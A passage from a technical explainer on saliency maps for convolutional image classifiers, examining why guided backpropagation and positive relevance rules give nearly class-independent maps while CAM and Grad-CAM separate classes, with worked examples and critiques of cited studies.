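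Each filter is a list of weights, so it is a vector in the same space as the patch. At this patch, the map is a sum of the filters whose ReLU is on, each multiplied by the signal that reaches it from the class score. A ReLU is on when the angle between its filter and the patch is less than 90 degrees. If the filters point in random directions, the components of the active ones perpendicular to the patch tend to cancel, and their average points in the direction of the patch.

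Suppose the patch is (1, 0) and there are six filters of length 1, spaced evenly around a circle. Three are active, at 0°, 60° and −60°, and their plain sum is (2, 0), exactly the direction of the patch. The signals decide how far the map departs from this direction:

| Signals to the filters at 0°, 60°, −60° | True gradient | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Class A: 1, −1, 1 | (1, −1.73), at −60° | (1.5, −0.87), at −30° |
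| Class B: 1, 1, −1 | (1, 1.73), at 60° | (1.5, 0.87), at 30° |

The gradients of the two classes are 120° apart, but the guided maps are only 60° apart, with the patch halfway between them. The backward ReLU removed the filters that would have turned each map away from the patch.

With many filters, the remaining differences average out. The signals in this network are the class weights of the fully connected layer, and the class affects the map only through them. After the backward ReLU they are never negative, and if c is the standard deviation of the weights, their average is c/√(2π) for every class. Because the signals are independent of the filters, the average of the products is the product of the averages:

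average contribution of a filter = c²/(2π) × patch / (length of patch)

The map no longer depends on the class. Without the backward ReLU, the average signal is zero, so the image disappears from the map too, leaving only random fluctuations. This is why the true gradient of a random network looks like noise.

The number of filters needed for a good approximation grows with the number of weights in each filter. Convolutional filters are small, and Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters at most, each with 3 × 3 × 3 weights, would bring the error below 0.1. In a fully connected layer, each unit covers the entire image, so by the same formula a 224 × 224 image in three colours would need roughly 15 million units.

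Their experiments support this. A random convolutional network with 256 filters of 7 × 7 × 3 weights produced a recognisable cat, while a fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units produced noise. Even on an image shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units produced a worse picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

The last step of the proof puts the overlapping patches back together, assuming that they all have the same length. In a real photograph they don't, so the result is closer to a copy of the image in which faint patches look stronger than they should. This barely affects the conclusion, because the copy still doesn't depend on the class.

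### From random networks to trained ones

For a random network without pooling, DeconvNet produces noise, but adding max pooling makes it behave much like guided backpropagation. Max pooling sends the signal back only to the position that held the maximum. A position whose ReLU is off has an output of zero and is rarely the maximum, so these pooling switches have roughly the same effect as the condition y > 0, which DeconvNet lacks. The match is imperfect because one position receives the signal even when every position in a neighbourhood is zero, and only one receives it when several are active. Nie and colleagues suggest that this explains the odd texture in DeconvNet maps. Adding filters brings guided backpropagation's maps ever closer to the image but doesn't remove this error from DeconvNet.

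Extra layers change little as long as the weights are random. The signal that reaches the first layer is then a sum of many nearly independent terms, so it behaves like independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero, and the argument for one layer still applies. The derivation ignores the influence of any single weight on whether a ReLU is on, which is a reasonable approximation in wide layers.

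Trained weights are a bigger problem for the theory because the filters no longer point in all directions. Many filters in the first layer respond to edges, so patches without edges activate few of them and fade from the map. Later layers filter out more of the image. Nie and colleagues therefore claim only partial recovery of the image for trained networks. This fits the typical guided map, which shows the outlines of the main object on an empty background.

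Partial recovery doesn't imply that the maps are the same for every class. To argue that they are, Nie and colleagues picked two units at random from the first fully connected layer of VGG-16 and plotted histograms of their incoming weights. Because the histograms were very similar, they conclude that all units in this layer send back almost the same signal. This is the weakest step in the argument, because two units can have the same histogram and still put their large weights on different features. The conclusion would follow if the weights were arranged effectively at random, but a histogram doesn't show how they are arranged.

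The experiments on trained networks are more convincing than the derivation. Nie and colleagues loaded trained weights into VGG-16 from the bottom up and left the remaining layers random. As they loaded more convolutional layers, the guided map lost more of the background. Once all the convolutional blocks had trained weights, training the fully connected layers made almost no difference to the map. Those layers turn the features into class scores, so the guided map can contain very little about how the network tells classes apart. Guided backpropagation and DeconvNet maps also hardly changed when the panda photograph was altered, unlike the gradient map.

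*Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks* argues that guided maps do contain some class information. Gu and Tresp fine-tuned VGG-16 on PASCAL VOC and compared the maps for pairs of classes present in the same photograph. Nearly every pixel was marked in both maps or in neither. But the average brightness of the two maps, measured before scaling, differed by 0 to 80% of the larger value. Software normally scales each map to the same range, which hides such differences. A difference in overall brightness doesn't show which pixels belong to which class, so the two maps could still be the same picture at different strengths. Gu and Tresp also subtract scaled maps from each other to bring out smaller differences, which produces a contrastive map.

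### Positive relevance and products of matrices

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) identify a separate mechanism in *When Explanations Lie*, which studies methods that pass back "relevance" instead of a derivative. The relevance starts as the target class's score. At each layer, the method divides each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it, until the relevance reaches the pixels.

The z⁺-rule divides it in proportion to positive contributions only. If three inputs contribute 3, 1 and −2 to a neuron, they receive 75%, 25% and nothing. In symbols, if h_i is the output of neuron i and w_ij is the weight from i to neuron j in the next layer, then

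R_i = Σ_j [(h_i w_ij)⁺ / Σ_k (h_k w_kj)⁺] × R_j

where⁺ replaces negative numbers with zero. Deep Taylor decomposition and excitation backpropagation use this rule, and so does a common version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), known as LRP-α1β0.

For a given image, each layer's rule is a table of fractions, that is, a matrix with no negative entries. The complete map is a product of these matrices applied to a vector v that selects the class:

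map = Z₁ Z₂ … Z_n v

Products of non-negative matrices tend towards rank 1, where all columns point in the same direction. Such a matrix has the form c γᵀ, where c and γ are fixed vectors, and applying it to v gives c multiplied by the number γ · v. The choice of class can then change only the strength or sign of the map, not the position of its marks. Scaling for display removes the difference in strength.

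A small matrix shows how fast this happens:

A = (1/3) [[2, 1], [1, 2]]

Class 1 starts as the vector (1, 0) and class 2 as (0, 1), and we multiply both by A repeatedly. The cosine measures how closely two vectors agree in direction. It is 0 when they are at a right angle and 1 when they point in the same direction.

| Factors of A | Class 1 | Class 2 | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
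| 1 | (0.667, 0.333) | (0.333, 0.667) | 0.80 |
| 2 | (0.556, 0.444) | (0.444, 0.556) | 0.976 |
| 3 | (0.519, 0.481) | (0.481, 0.519) | 0.997 |

Each multiplication mixes the two entries and reduces the difference between the classes to a third. After three layers, the angle between the two classes' vectors has fallen from 90° to about 4°.

Sixt and colleagues prove a more general version of this. The columns of the first matrix span a cone. Every column of the next product is a non-negative mixture of those columns, so it lies inside the cone, and the cone shrinks with each further matrix until only one direction is left. The theorem requires the matrices in the sequence to approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are at right angles. This excludes the identity matrix, for example, which mixes nothing and keeps the classes apart however often we apply it.

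Negative entries can prevent the convergence, but they don't always. If we change the top-right entry of A from 1 to −1, the columns are at right angles in A and in every power of it. But if both off-diagonal entries are −1, the cosine between the columns goes to −1 instead of 1 as the power grows, so the two classes end up with the same map in opposite colours.

The theorem concerns infinitely many matrices, but networks have only tens of layers, so Sixt and colleagues simulated random matrices with the sizes of VGG-16's layers. Products of non-negative matrices converged exponentially and reached the limit of numerical precision after seven multiplications. The simulation treated every convolution as mixing features only at a single position, so it ignored mixing between positions. In a real network, fully connected layers mix all positions and meet the theorem's conditions. A 1 × 1 convolution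 mixes only the features at each position, so the relevance converges separately at each one and can still differ in strength between them. Overlapping 3 × 3 convolutions fall between these two cases.

A common compromise uses a signed rule in the fully connected layers and a positive one in the convolutional layers. In VGG-16, Sixt and colleagues found that this let the map change with the later layers, but mainly by making coarse regions of the same picture stronger or weaker. It didn't solve the problem in ResNet-50, whose last convolutional layers have only 7 by 7 positions. Contrastive fixes, which subtract one class's relevance from another's, don't remove the convergence.

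### Comparing a class with a random one

Sixt and colleagues tested the prediction on 200 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph and method, they made a map for the correct class and one for a random class, then compared the two by structural similarity (SSIM), a score that equals 1 for identical images. In VGG-16, the converging methods scored very close to 1, and the others between 0.4 and 0.8. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, LRP-α1β0 maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" looked the same, and subtracting one from the other left almost nothing.

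Two maps with an SSIM of 0.8 can still be very similar, and SSIM doesn't measure whether the highlighted area moved to the right object. The test therefore measures class sensitivity rather than class discrimination.

To trace where the information disappears, they replaced the signal at a late layer with two random vectors, propagated both backward, and measured the cosine between them at each layer. The cosine rose to at least 0.99 for nearly all the modified rules, including LRP-α2β1, which lets some negative relevance through. With LRP-α5β4, which lets more through, the vectors converged less in VGG-16 but still considerably in ResNet-50, and the maps were noisier. In a six-layer network, the median cosine for LRP-α1β0 was within a millionth of 1, so the problem isn't limited to very deep networks.

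DeepLIFT was the only modified rule that passed. It propagates finite differences between the image and a reference image, such as a blurred copy, back through the network, and it keeps positive and negative relevance in separate streams. A negative weight can move relevance from one stream to the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange, DeepLIFT converged like the others, which is good evidence that the exchange prevents convergence. Their evidence is weaker for the PatternAttribution method, because they could not prove that it converges and relied on measurements from a single set of matrices.

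The rank-1 theorem doesn't cover guided backpropagation, whose filters can have negative weights and whose backward ReLU makes the pass non-linear, so the map is not a fixed matrix applied to the class vector. Sixt and colleagues call this a different failure and refer to Nie and colleagues for the explanation, although random signals also aligned in guided backpropagation.

They offer several reasons why few people had noticed the problem. Users can blame the network for an odd map, and most photographs in the usual datasets contain only one object. The problem may also matter little in some applications. For instance, a map of brain scans for Alzheimer's disease can rely on local features that indicate the disease wherever they occur.

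### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) had earlier tested the same methods by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, starting with the class scores and working down to the pixels. At each stage, they compared the new maps with the originals. A method that gives the same map for a trained network and a randomized one cannot help anyone find faults in the trained network.

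The test is also relevant to the target class, because choosing a class means choosing one set of weights in the last layer. If a map doesn't change when those weights become random, it can't change much when we pick another class. But a map that does change with the weights can still mark the wrong animal.

Adebayo and colleagues reported that the plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. The maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not change, however many layers they randomised. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided-backpropagation map. They also found that these maps strikingly resembled the output of an edge detector, which needs neither a model nor training data.

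Part of this result came from a programming error. Sixt and colleagues obtained different guided-backpropagation maps when they repeated the test, and confirmed that a bug in the original code had kept the maps identical when the early layers were randomised. With the bug corrected, guided maps do depend on the early layers, but hardly on the late ones. This agrees with Nie and colleagues' results on partly trained networks, where randomising only the first convolutional layer blurred the map and randomising a late one did little. The late layers are what matter for the question of untargeted classes, so the criticism of guided backpropagation still holds.

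With gradient times input and integrated gradients, Adebayo and colleagues could still make out the bird in a photograph's map after randomising several blocks of layers, because multiplying by the pixel values copies the photograph's structure into the map. The rank correlation also remained high when they ignored signs. When they kept the signs, it dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers became random, so the maps had changed in a way that is easy to miss by eye.

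In a second experiment, they shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation still gave positive values to most of the strokes of a handwritten digit, which would have looked like a sensible explanation to anyone who didn't know the labels had been shuffled.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) later found that every method in its comparison that leaves the gradient unmodified was sensitive to the weights, and so was DeepLIFT. Sixt and colleagues had found the same division in their experiments.

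### One explanation for both kinds of rule

Guided backpropagation and the z⁺-rule produce similar pictures, but the theories above explain them separately. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, propose a single cause. They observe that guided backpropagation, LRP, deep Taylor decomposition and RectGrad (which blocks signals below a threshold) all remove terms that would make the backward signal less aligned with the layer's activations. Alignment here means the cosine between the signal and the activations or, at the input, between the map and the image.

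Their first theorem resembles that of Nie and colleagues but does not require the weights to follow a normal distribution. In a random network with one hidden layer and many filters, the map approximates the image if the weights have mean zero and are equally likely to point in any direction.

By the second theorem, if the signal arriving at a layer already matches the layer's activations, the signal leaving it will match the image at least as well as if the arriving signal had been random. Alignment in upper layers therefore improves alignment in lower ones. The theorem assumes that the weight vectors of any two neurons are at right angles and have the same length, which is approximately true of large random layers.

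Zheng and colleagues claim that their account does three things that the earlier theories don't. It covers both guided backpropagation and the positive rules. It explains why erasing the brightest pixels changes the network's output. Those pixels feed many active neurons, so removing them disrupts almost any decision, and a map can therefore do well on erasure tests without being specific to the target. Finally, it predicts that damaging the late layers in a way that breaks the alignment will change the maps, whereas random weights leave the alignment intact.

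To check this prediction, they deleted weights instead of randomising them. In a fully connected layer they kept the connections from only 0.25% of the input neurons, and in convolutional layers they kept only the first row and column of each filter. The maps lost much of their content, whereas randomising the weights had little effect. Zheng and colleagues present this as evidence against the rank-1 theory, which they take to imply that no change to the late layers can matter. But Sixt and colleagues make a weaker claim. Their theorem excludes zero columns and columns at right angles, both of which heavy deletion might create, and they expect convolutional layers to converge only partly across positions. The experiment shows that the effect on the maps depends on how the weights are changed, but it doesn't refute the theorem.

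A similar reservation applies to their comparison with Nie and colleagues. Random weights spread evenly over a ring aligned the maps about as well as normally distributed ones, and weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 did worse. This supports the assumption about direction, but results for other distributions cannot contradict a proof that covers only normally distributed weights.

The alignment account also fits trained networks less well than random ones. In a trained VGG-16, the neurons' weight vectors were further from being at right angles to each other and varied more in length, and the maps were less aligned with the image. Switching more layers from the gradient's rule to a modified rule still increased the alignment, so the mechanism also operates in the trained network, but more weakly. Zheng and colleagues conclude that these maps show the input information a network uses,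 not a score for each pixel. Even if they are right, that information is what gets through the network's filters, and most of it is the same whichever class we ask about.

### Why this is not the gradient's problem

Guided backpropagation's results do not carry over to the gradient, although the two are easy to confuse because of the name "backpropagation" and because they differ by only one condition. In the gradient J(x)ᵀ w_c, the class weights can still turn the shared table J into very different maps, even ones with opposite signs, and a mark on the dog can reflect a real effect of the dog's pixels on the cat score.

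A converged positive rule replaces J with a matrix in which the class weights can only change the strength of the map. With guided backpropagation, the class influences which signals get through each layer, but averaging over many non-negative signals gives nearly the same map for every class. The dog appears in the cat map because it is in the photograph and has clear edges. It would appear there even in an untrained network with random weights.

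Remedies that work for the gradient therefore don't work for these rules. Multiplying the gradient by the pixel values separated the cat from the dog in the two-animal example, but if the guided map is approximately the image x, multiplying it by x gives approximately x², which is again the same for every class.

Sixt and colleagues note that SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, CAM and Grad-CAM avoid the convergence problem, although they may have other problems. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by one from guided backpropagation, which does have the convergence problem. Guided backpropagation supplies the fine detail, but if the combined map marks the cat for "cat" and the dog for "dog", nearly all of that separation comes from Grad-CAM.

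## How activation-based maps separate classes

Grad-CAM separated the cat from the dog in the photograph, but guided backpropagation did not. The reason is easiest to see in CAM, an older method that works only on networks whose class score is a sum over positions.

### CAM divides the score among positions

Write A_k(i, j) for the value of feature map k in row i and column j, and Z for the number of positions. In a network that ends in global average pooling, the score of class c is

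S_c = Σ_k w_k,c × [(1/Z) Σ_ij A_k(i, j)] + b_c

where b_c is the bias. The order of addition doesn't matter, so we can add over the features first and over the positions afterwards:

S_c = (1/Z) Σ_ij M_c(i, j) + b_c

M_c(i, j) = Σ_k w_k,c × A_k(i, j)

M_c is the class activation map. The score is the map's average plus the bias, so each position contributes exactly M_c(i, j)/Z. The bias is the same for every image and isn't tied to any position. Unlike the input gradient, this decomposition involves no linear approximation.

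The shares are exact for positions in the last convolutional layer, but not for pixels. Each value in that layer depends on a patch of the photograph that is usually much larger than the block it colours in the enlarged map. Zhou and colleagues enlarge the map and treat each block as the source of its value, which is reasonable as long as the network roughly preserves the image's layout.

Most networks of the time did not end this way, so Zhou and colleagues rebuilt three of them. They removed the last layers, added a convolutional layer with 1,024 feature maps, average pooling and a new output layer, and fine-tuned the result on ImageNet's 1.3 million training images. Classification error mostly rose by one or two percentage points, but AlexNet's rose from 42.6% to 51.1%. Adding two convolutional layers reduced it to 44.9%. To locate objects, they drew a box around the largest connected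 area above 20% of the map's maximum. For the top five predictions, the rebuilt GoogLeNet had a localisation error of 43.0%, compared with 50.6% for boxes from the input gradient of the original GoogLeNet. Object locations were not used to train either network.

### The two-animal example with CAM

In the two-animal example, the features (cat, dog, fur) are (4, 0, 2) on the left and (0, 3, 2) on the right. Their weights are (1, −1, 0.5) for the cat score and (−1, 1, 0.5) for the dog score, with no bias term.

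| | Left region (cat) | Right region (dog) | Average (class score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target: cat | 4 − 0 + 1 = 5 | 0 − 3 + 1 = −2 | 1.5 |
| Target: dog | −4 + 0 + 1 = −3 | 0 + 3 + 1 = 4 | 0.5 |

These values are twice those of gradient times input, which gave 2.5 and −1.0 for the cat and −1.5 and 2.0 for the dog. They are doubled because CAM shows each share before dividing by Z, the number of positions, which is two here. The two maps otherwise match exactly because this network has no constant terms and each region's features depend only on that region's pixels. Neither is true in a real network, so the two maps differ.

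A method that uses the gradient at the pixels separates the cat from the dog as well as CAM does if it keeps the gradient's sign and multiplies the gradient by what is present at each pixel. The heatmap of Simonyan and colleagues does neither, so CAM's advantage over it here does not come from avoiding gradients. The next table repeats the changes used earlier to separate the causes of the mark on the dog in the gradient's cat map, and adds the CAM values.

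| Version of the example | CAM for the cat, left | CAM for the cat, right | Gradient heatmap, right as a share of left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | −2 | 100% |
| Fur has no weight in the cat score | 4 | −3 | 100% |
| Dog feature has no weight in the cat score | 5 | 1 | 33% |
| A nearly blank patch replaces the dog | 5 | 0.15 | 100% |

CAM gives the nearly blank patch 3% of the cat's value because it multiplies by the feature maps, which are almost zero there. In the first two versions, the sign distinguishes the dog from the cat.

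### Grad-CAM gets the same weights from the gradient

CAM reads its weights directly from the last layer of the network, whereas Grad-CAM computes a weight for each feature map by averaging the gradient of the class score over all positions:

α_k,c = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂S_c/∂A_k(i, j)

It then adds up the weighted feature maps and sets negative values to zero:

L_c(i, j) = max(0, Σ_k α_k,c × A_k(i, j))

In a network with global average pooling, a small increase in A_k(i, j) raises the average of feature map k by 1/Z of that increase, and the score for class c by w_k,c/Z of it. The derivative of the score is therefore w_k,c/Z at every position. Grad-CAM averages these equal derivatives, so α_k,c = w_k,c/Z and, before the final ReLU, Grad-CAM is CAM divided by Z. Scaling the map for display removes this factor. In the two-animal example, the Grad-CAM weights for the cat are 0.5, −0.5 and 0.25, which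 give 2.5 and −1.0, the same as gradient times input.

The reported errors are consistent with this. On GoogLeNet, which already has the pooling layer, Selvaraju and colleagues list the same localisation errors for CAM and Grad-CAM, 60.09% for the top prediction and 49.34% for the top five. Grad-CAM's advantage on VGG-16, which has no such layer, is that it doesn't require changing the network. The version of VGG-16 rebuilt for CAM misclassified 33.4% of the images, compared with 30.4% for the original, while the localisation errors for the top prediction were close, at 57.2% for CAM and 56.5% for Grad-CAM.

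Rebuffi and colleagues describe Grad-CAM in pooled networks as gradient times activation, summed over the feature maps, with negative results removed. In other networks the derivative can vary between positions, and averaging it means the score is no longer divided exactly among them. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, analyse networks that end in one fully connected layer without pooling, where each feature has a separate weight at each position. If a feature has the value 2 in both the left and right regions of an image, with a weight of 2 on the left and −1 on the right, it adds 4 to the score on the left and subtracts 2 on the right. Grad-CAM averages the two weights to 0.5 and gives both regions a value of 1, so it marks the right region as evidence for the class although the feature lowers the score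 there.

Draelos and Carin propose an alternative, HiResCAM, which multiplies each derivative by the activation at the same position before adding up the features. This gives 4 and −2 in the example. They prove that the values are the true contributions for any network ending in a single fully connected layer, provided HiResCAM uses the last convolutional layer. In a network with global average pooling, CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM coincide. The proof doesn't cover VGG-16, which has several fully connected layers.

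Averaging the gradient also makes Grad-CAM less useful at earlier layers. Rebuffi and colleagues argue that any information the gradient carries about the class at those layers is in how it varies across positions, and averaging removes that variation. Selvaraju and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to successive layers of a 200-layer ResNet. The maps located the cat and the dog correctly throughout the last group of layers, but not in earlier groups, where the feature maps have a different resolution.

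### What the final ReLU removes

Before the final ReLU, the cat map in the two-animal example is (5, −2) and the dog map is (−3, 4), on CAM's scale. After it, they are (5, 0) and (0, 4). Each map now shows only the animal a person would expect, partly because the ReLU has removed the negative values. The dog still lowers the network's cat score, but the cat map no longer shows this, and its average has risen from 1.5, the actual score, to 2.5.

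Zhou and colleagues define CAM without this ReLU, so their map keeps its negative values. A box drawn around values above 20% of the maximum still excludes them. Reversing the sign of the gradient recovers the values that the ReLU removes. For the cat, (5, −2) becomes (−5, 2), and the ReLU then keeps only the 2 for the dog.

The ReLU acts after the features have been added up, so it does not remove evidence against the target where stronger evidence for the target outweighs it. It can also leave marks on other animals. If the dog feature has no weight in the cat score, the fur gives the right region a value of 1, and the dog remains in the cat map at 20% of the cat's brightness. In the original example, the dog feature outweighs the fur, so the ReLU hides both the dog feature's negative contribution and the fur's positive one.

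Selvaraju and colleagues found that removing the ReLU raised the localisation error for the top prediction on ImageNet from 59.65% to 74.98%. They interpret negative values as "confusion between multiple occurring classes". That description doesn't fit the two-animal example well, because the negative value there correctly shows that the dog lowers the cat score. Part of the increase may instead come from scaling. If software shifts the map (5, −2) so that its lowest value becomes zero, an empty background patch with a value of 0 gets 2/7, or 29%, of full brightness. Selvaraju and colleagues drew their boxes at 15% of the maximum, so such a patch could fall inside the box.

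Localisation error is a poor guide to how well maps separate classes. Another of their variations replaced every derivative with its absolute value before averaging, and the error fell slightly, to 58.19%. In the two-animal example, this change gives both classes the weights (1, 1, 0.5), so the cat map and the dog map both become (5, 4). An earlier version of the Grad-CAM paper warns that the measure does not fully capture class discrimination, because most ImageNet images contain only one class. Using guided backpropagation's rule inside Grad-CAM also lowered the error slightly, to 59.14%, but made the maps less class-discriminative.

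### The class weights do the separating

In a network with global average pooling, the gradient at the last convolutional layer has the same value at every position of a feature map, so on its own it contains no information about location. The spatial information in a heatmap comes entirely from the feature maps. These are the same for every class, so heatmaps for different classes differ only in the weights applied to the maps.

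Zhou and colleagues showed this indirectly by keeping a network's features and replacing its classes. They trained a linear classifier on the pooled features of their rebuilt GoogLeNet to recognise new categories, including human actions, and used the new weights to make maps. They did not retrain the convolutional layers, which had been trained to recognise objects. The maps highlighted the toothbrush for "brushing teeth" and the chainsaw for "cutting trees", rather than the people.

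A method that leaves out the class weights cannot do this. Bany Muhammad and Yeasin (2020), in *Eigen-CAM*, combine the feature maps using their first principal component, which is the weighting that preserves as much of the feature maps' overall strength as a single map can. The calculation uses neither the class scores nor the weights that produce them. Its steps are:

1. Arrange the feature values in a table O, with one row for each position and one column for each feature.
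2. Factor the table by singular value decomposition, O = U Σ Vᵀ.
3. Multiply O by the first column of V to get one value per position.

In the two-animal example, O has the rows (4, 0, 2) and (0, 3, 2). The first column of V is approximately (0.78, 0.27, 0.57), and the map is (4.25, 1.93). The dog has 45% of the cat's brightness whichever class we ask about. The second component happens to give the two animals opposite signs here, but the calculation does not determine which sign belongs to which class.

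Eigen-CAM nevertheless located objects well, with an error of 47.7% on VGG-16, compared with 56.5% for Grad-CAM and 57.2% for CAM. It had the lowest error on four of the five networks tested. The comparison is uneven because Bany Muhammad and Yeasin scored their method on the whole validation set but credited the others only where the classifier's prediction was correct. Even so, a map that ignores the class can evidently locate the main object in a photograph.

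They also present Eigen-CAM's independence from the classifier as robustness. VGG-16 labelled one photograph "dogsled", with "collie" in second place, and they report that Eigen-CAM localised the features of a collie. But the method produced only one map for that photograph, so the map applies equally to "dogsled" and "collie". When they altered images to fool the network, the Eigen-CAM maps hardly changed, while the Grad-CAM maps did. This suggests that the dominant pattern in the features survived the alteration, but it cannot show why the network changed its answer. *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* likewise notes that Eigen-CAM does not reflect the contribution to the class prediction.

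*Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025) also lists methods that use the class but not gradients. Score-CAM lays each feature map over the image as a mask, runs the masked image through the network and uses the resulting class score as that map's weight. Ablation-CAM replaces a feature map with zeros or its average and bases the map's weight on how much the class score changes. Both methods can produce different maps for a cat and a dog. A gradient-free method may therefore use class information or lack it.

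### Guided Grad-CAM is a product of two maps

Grad-CAM maps are coarse. Selvaraju and colleagues point out that a blob over the cat doesn't show why the network chose "tiger cat" in particular. Guided Grad-CAM adds detail by multiplying the enlarged Grad-CAM map, pixel by pixel, by the guided-backpropagation map for the same class, so the result is zero wherever either map is zero.

We can find out which map carries the class information by multiplying a Grad-CAM map for one class by a guided map for another. In the two-animal example, Grad-CAM after its ReLU gives (2.5, 0) for the cat and (0, 2) for the dog. The table shows the product of each of these with the guided map for each class.

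| Target of Grad-CAM | Target of guided backpropagation | Left region (cat), p and q | Right region (dog), p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Cat | (1.875, −0.625) | (0, 0) |
| Cat | Dog | (0.625, 0.625) | (0, 0) |
| Dog | Cat | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Dog | Dog | (0, 0) | (−0.5, 1.5) |

The marks always fall on the animal chosen for Grad-CAM. Changing the target of guided backpropagation changes only the pattern within that animal. In a network such as VGG-16, where guided maps hardly depend on the class, even the pattern would barely change.

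The fine detail in the combined map is less trustworthy than the location. Selvaraju and colleagues note that the map for "tiger cat" shows the stripes, which they describe as important for predicting that kind of cat. The network may well use the stripes, but guided backpropagation tends to show strong edges for any class, so stripes inside the area Grad-CAM selects would probably appear even if they had little effect on the "tiger cat" score.

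This also explains why Guided Grad-CAM can be class-discriminative and still fail the random-weights test of Adebayo and colleagues. The combined map's texture resembles an edge detector's output, but its marks move from the cat to the dog when the target class changes, which an edge detector could not produce.

### Can people tell which class a map is for?

Selvaraju and colleagues also tested class discrimination with human participants. They took photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007 that contained exactly two labelled categories, and made maps for one category at a time with VGG-16 and AlexNet, both fine-tuned on that collection. Applying four methods to 90 pairs of image and category gave 360 maps. The 43 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, saw a map without the original photograph and answered the question "Which of the two object categories is depicted in the image?"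 Each map received nine answers, for a total of 810 per method.

| Method | Correct answers, on its own | Correct answers, multiplied by Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 44.44% | 61.23% |
| Deconvolution (DeconvNet) | 53.33% | 60.37% |

The earlier version of the paper gives 61.23% for deconvolution with Grad-CAM too. Guessing between two categories would be right half the time, so people learned little or nothing about the target from deconvolution or guided backpropagation alone. With guided backpropagation, their accuracy was below 50%. Multiplying guided backpropagation by Grad-CAM raised accuracy by 16.79 percentage points, which is the study's best evidence that Grad-CAM supplies class information people can use.

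The improvement for deconvolution was only about 7 points, and the paper gives no margins of error. Answers about the same map are not independent, so if we count the 90 pairs instead of the 810 answers, each percentage has a standard error of about 5 points. This improvement could therefore be due to chance. Chance could also explain why the paper found deconvolution more class-discriminative than guided backpropagation.

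Even with Grad-CAM added, people were wrong almost 40% of the time. Some maps may have marked the wrong object, while others may have marked the right one but left it unrecognisable. The study can't separate these two kinds of error because participants had to identify the object from the map alone. It also didn't test Grad-CAM alone, probably because its blurred maps show no recognisable object without the photograph. The answers don't measure faithfulness either, since a cut-out of the requested object would also have scored well.

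## When activation-based maps mark the same region for different classes

Grad-CAM uses the same feature maps for every class, so if it gives high weights for two classes to feature maps that are strong in the same place, both heatmaps mark that place. Williamson and colleagues found this to be common. On three of the four networks they tested, Grad-CAM's heatmaps for the two most probable classes failed a deliberately lenient test of class sensitivity. Some of the overlap may be correct, though, and the failures don't all have the same cause.

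### Overlap between the two most probable classes

For each photograph, Williamson and colleagues compared the maps for its two most probable classes and measured how much their brightest 5% of pixels overlapped. A method passes if the median overlap is significantly below 50% (one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, 5% level).

Williamson and colleagues drew 1,000 validation images at random and kept only those that the network classified correctly. (In a smaller sample selected by the same rule, about 80% qualified.) The table gives the p-values for networks trained on ImageNet. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM that also uses second and third derivatives, and LayerCAM weights each position by its own gradient where that gradient is positive. DenseNet appears twice because they took its maps from two different layers.

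| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | ConvNeXt-Large | DenseNet-201, last convolution | DenseNet-201, last normalisation layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 1 | 0.87 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 1 | < 0.0001 | 0.018 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| LayerCAM | 1 | 1 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| Ablation-CAM | 1 | 1 | 1 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| Score-CAM | < 0.0001 | 1 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |

CASE, the paper's own contrastive version of Grad-CAM, passed in every column.

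Failing to reject a hypothesis doesn't prove it, but some of the non-significant results in this table support it more strongly than others. For Grad-CAM on ResNet and VGG, the one-sided p-value of 1 means that the overlaps were mostly above 50%, and a test in the opposite direction would have been significant. On ConvNeXt, the opposite test would give a p-value of about 0.13, so the typical overlap could be on either side of 50%.

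None of these p-values shows that two maps were identical. A p-value of 1 could come from a median overlap of 60% or 95%, and with hundreds of images, a p-value below 0.0001 could come from a median overlap of 5% or 45%.

Suppose the brightest 5% of each 224 by 224 pixel map forms a round spot. Each spot is about 57 pixels wide, and the two share less than 50% of their area once their centres are more than about 23 pixels apart, a tenth of the map's width. Two maps can therefore fail the test because their peaks nearly coincide, even if they differ everywhere else, while two maps that mark opposite ends of the same animal would pass.

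A method might also pass the test because its maps are blank. Williamson and colleagues note that Score-CAM often produced identical or absent maps in their printed ResNet examples, although it passed the test on that network. If a map is blank, its brightest 5% is an arbitrary set of pixels that will probably overlap little with any other map's. The paper doesn't report how many maps were blank.

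### Why DenseNet passed at one layer and failed at another

All five methods passed on DenseNet when Williamson and colleagues read the maps at the last convolution, but only Score-CAM passed at the last normalisation layer, just before the average pooling. The images and the network were the same, so a closer relationship between the classes cannot explain the difference.

Williamson and colleagues conclude that DenseNet's last convolution keeps classes apart because it has a few selective features. Fewer than 20 of its feature maps were active for a typical class, meaning that their average exceeded 0.001, compared with several hundred in the other networks and about 1,050 at DenseNet's normalisation layer. They also conclude that the layer closest to the classifier is not always the best one for a heatmap.

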